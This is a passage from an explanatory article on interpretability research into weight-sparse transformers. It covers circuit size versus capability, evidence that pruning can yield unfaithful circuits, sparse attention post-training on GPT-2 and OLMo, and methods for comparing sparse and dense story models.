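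Another circuit, which the researchers call only partially interpretable, tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type. A story model could use the same two steps to track characters, for example to remember what Tim is holding.

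#### The trade-off with capability

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce state-of-the-art models.

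A weight that makes sense in a small circuit for a chosen task also may not make sense elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tested single weights on the full range of training text. A language model described when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the description on new text. They could interpret 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones. Sparse training seems to help, but most of the weights remain unexplained.

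### When pruning invents a circuit

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, repeats the OpenAI experiments with models trained on SimpleStories. Again, sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But many of the circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

In the basic task, the model reads a text such as "when Rita" plus an action and has to predict "she". About ten parts of the model are enough to choose the right pronoun. The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit for this too, with about 30 parts and over 95 percent accuracy. The model surely has no such circuit, so pruning must have built one from parts that do other things.

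Pruning can also remove attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the text to the name. The pruned version attends equally to every token and still succeeds, because the only value channels it keeps respond almost exclusively to names. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

A third test used texts in which one character does something and a second character urges "him" or "her". The pronoun should match the first character. In the texts used for pruning, the two characters always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second character's gender. The full model got 81 percent of texts right when both characters had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But when the researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting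 points, many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on these same-gender texts.

The post attributes the problem to the pruning, not to sparse training. It also says that setting parts to zero may have made the circuits less faithful; Gao and colleagues set them to their averages instead. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition explained that, in general, someone free to remove any parts of a large network can choose removals whose side effects happen to add up to the right answer. The commenter recommended instead removing random subsets or subsets chosen to cause damage, as the rank-one methods do.

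The same concern applies to the Sparse Transformer. Its circuits come from a search over about 41,000 neurons, with everything else set to zero. The nonsense test would be easy to run on this model. If a search could also find a dozen neurons that make the model continue "something to" with "purple", the 11 neurons for "eat" would be much less convincing.

### Thinning the attention of existing models

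Training from scratch isn't the only option. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished model and train it further until its heads connect very few pairs of tokens. They give each pair a gate $G_{ij}$ that is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-q_i \cdot k_j)}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

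The attention shares $A_{ij}$ come from the usual softmax, which never makes a share exactly zero, so without gates every token would contribute a little. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the loss close to a target. The pressure to close gates rises when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
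| Training text | OpenWebText | Dolma |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

A 64-token text, the length used for GPT-2, has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier token. An average head uses 0.22 percent of these pairs, or about five.

Draye and colleagues then counted how many heads it takes to explain 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to repeat a sequence of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. The 9 heads show clear induction patterns. On the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals'. The number of heads fell only modestly on some tasks, so a sparse head may still take part in many computations.

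These models aren't story models, but the method applies to the part that the Sparse Transformer leaves dense. Using it on the Sparse Transformer might show which head carries the information about hunger to the end of the text.

### Whether sparse models compute like ordinary ones

A sparse model may not solve a task the way an ordinary model does. If so, we could understand its circuits clearly and still learn little about TinyStories-8M. A matching loss doesn't rule this out, because two models can make the same predictions using different computations.

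Gao and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. The tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict are mostly hard for a dense one too. Their losses on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models with different random seeds. But the high correlation probably reflects the text more than the models, since a surprising word is hard to predict by any method.

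More directly, the researchers train a sparse model together with a dense one. Learned maps called bridges translate activations between the two models before every attention block and MLP. Training requires that a forward pass can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with roughly the dense model's predictions. The researchers can then change one activation in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one.

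They tried this on a string with double quotation marks. In the sparse model, they shifted the channel that records the type of mark toward its value for single marks. When they translated this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. So the sparse model can help locate information that the dense model uses, but the bridge could translate correctly even if the dense model computed that information in different steps. Matching the two models during training also matters, because an independently trained model like the Sparse Transformer has no such link to a dense one.

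Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse MLP into a dense one by training 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons in the third layer. Each sparse neuron was represented mainly by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. For instance, one dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that predicts verbs after "they" with another that predicts expressions of time after "upon". This mixing is what superposition is expected to look like. But because the dense MLP learned from the sparse one, the result doesn't show that a dense story model trained only on text would contain the same neurons in compressed form.

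Ordinary models may also be less tangled than the objection assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. This makes a gap between sparse and dense models less likely to be fundamental, although a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read if each neuron serves several functions.

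A good way to compare two models is to look for shared mistakes. The bracket circuit averages over the text, so a model that uses it should fail on long nested lists. If a dense model of similar ability failed at about the same lengths, it would probably be averaging too. Story models are well suited to this test because Korznikov and colleagues have released a dense model that matches the Sparse Transformer's loss and was trained on the same stories in the same order.
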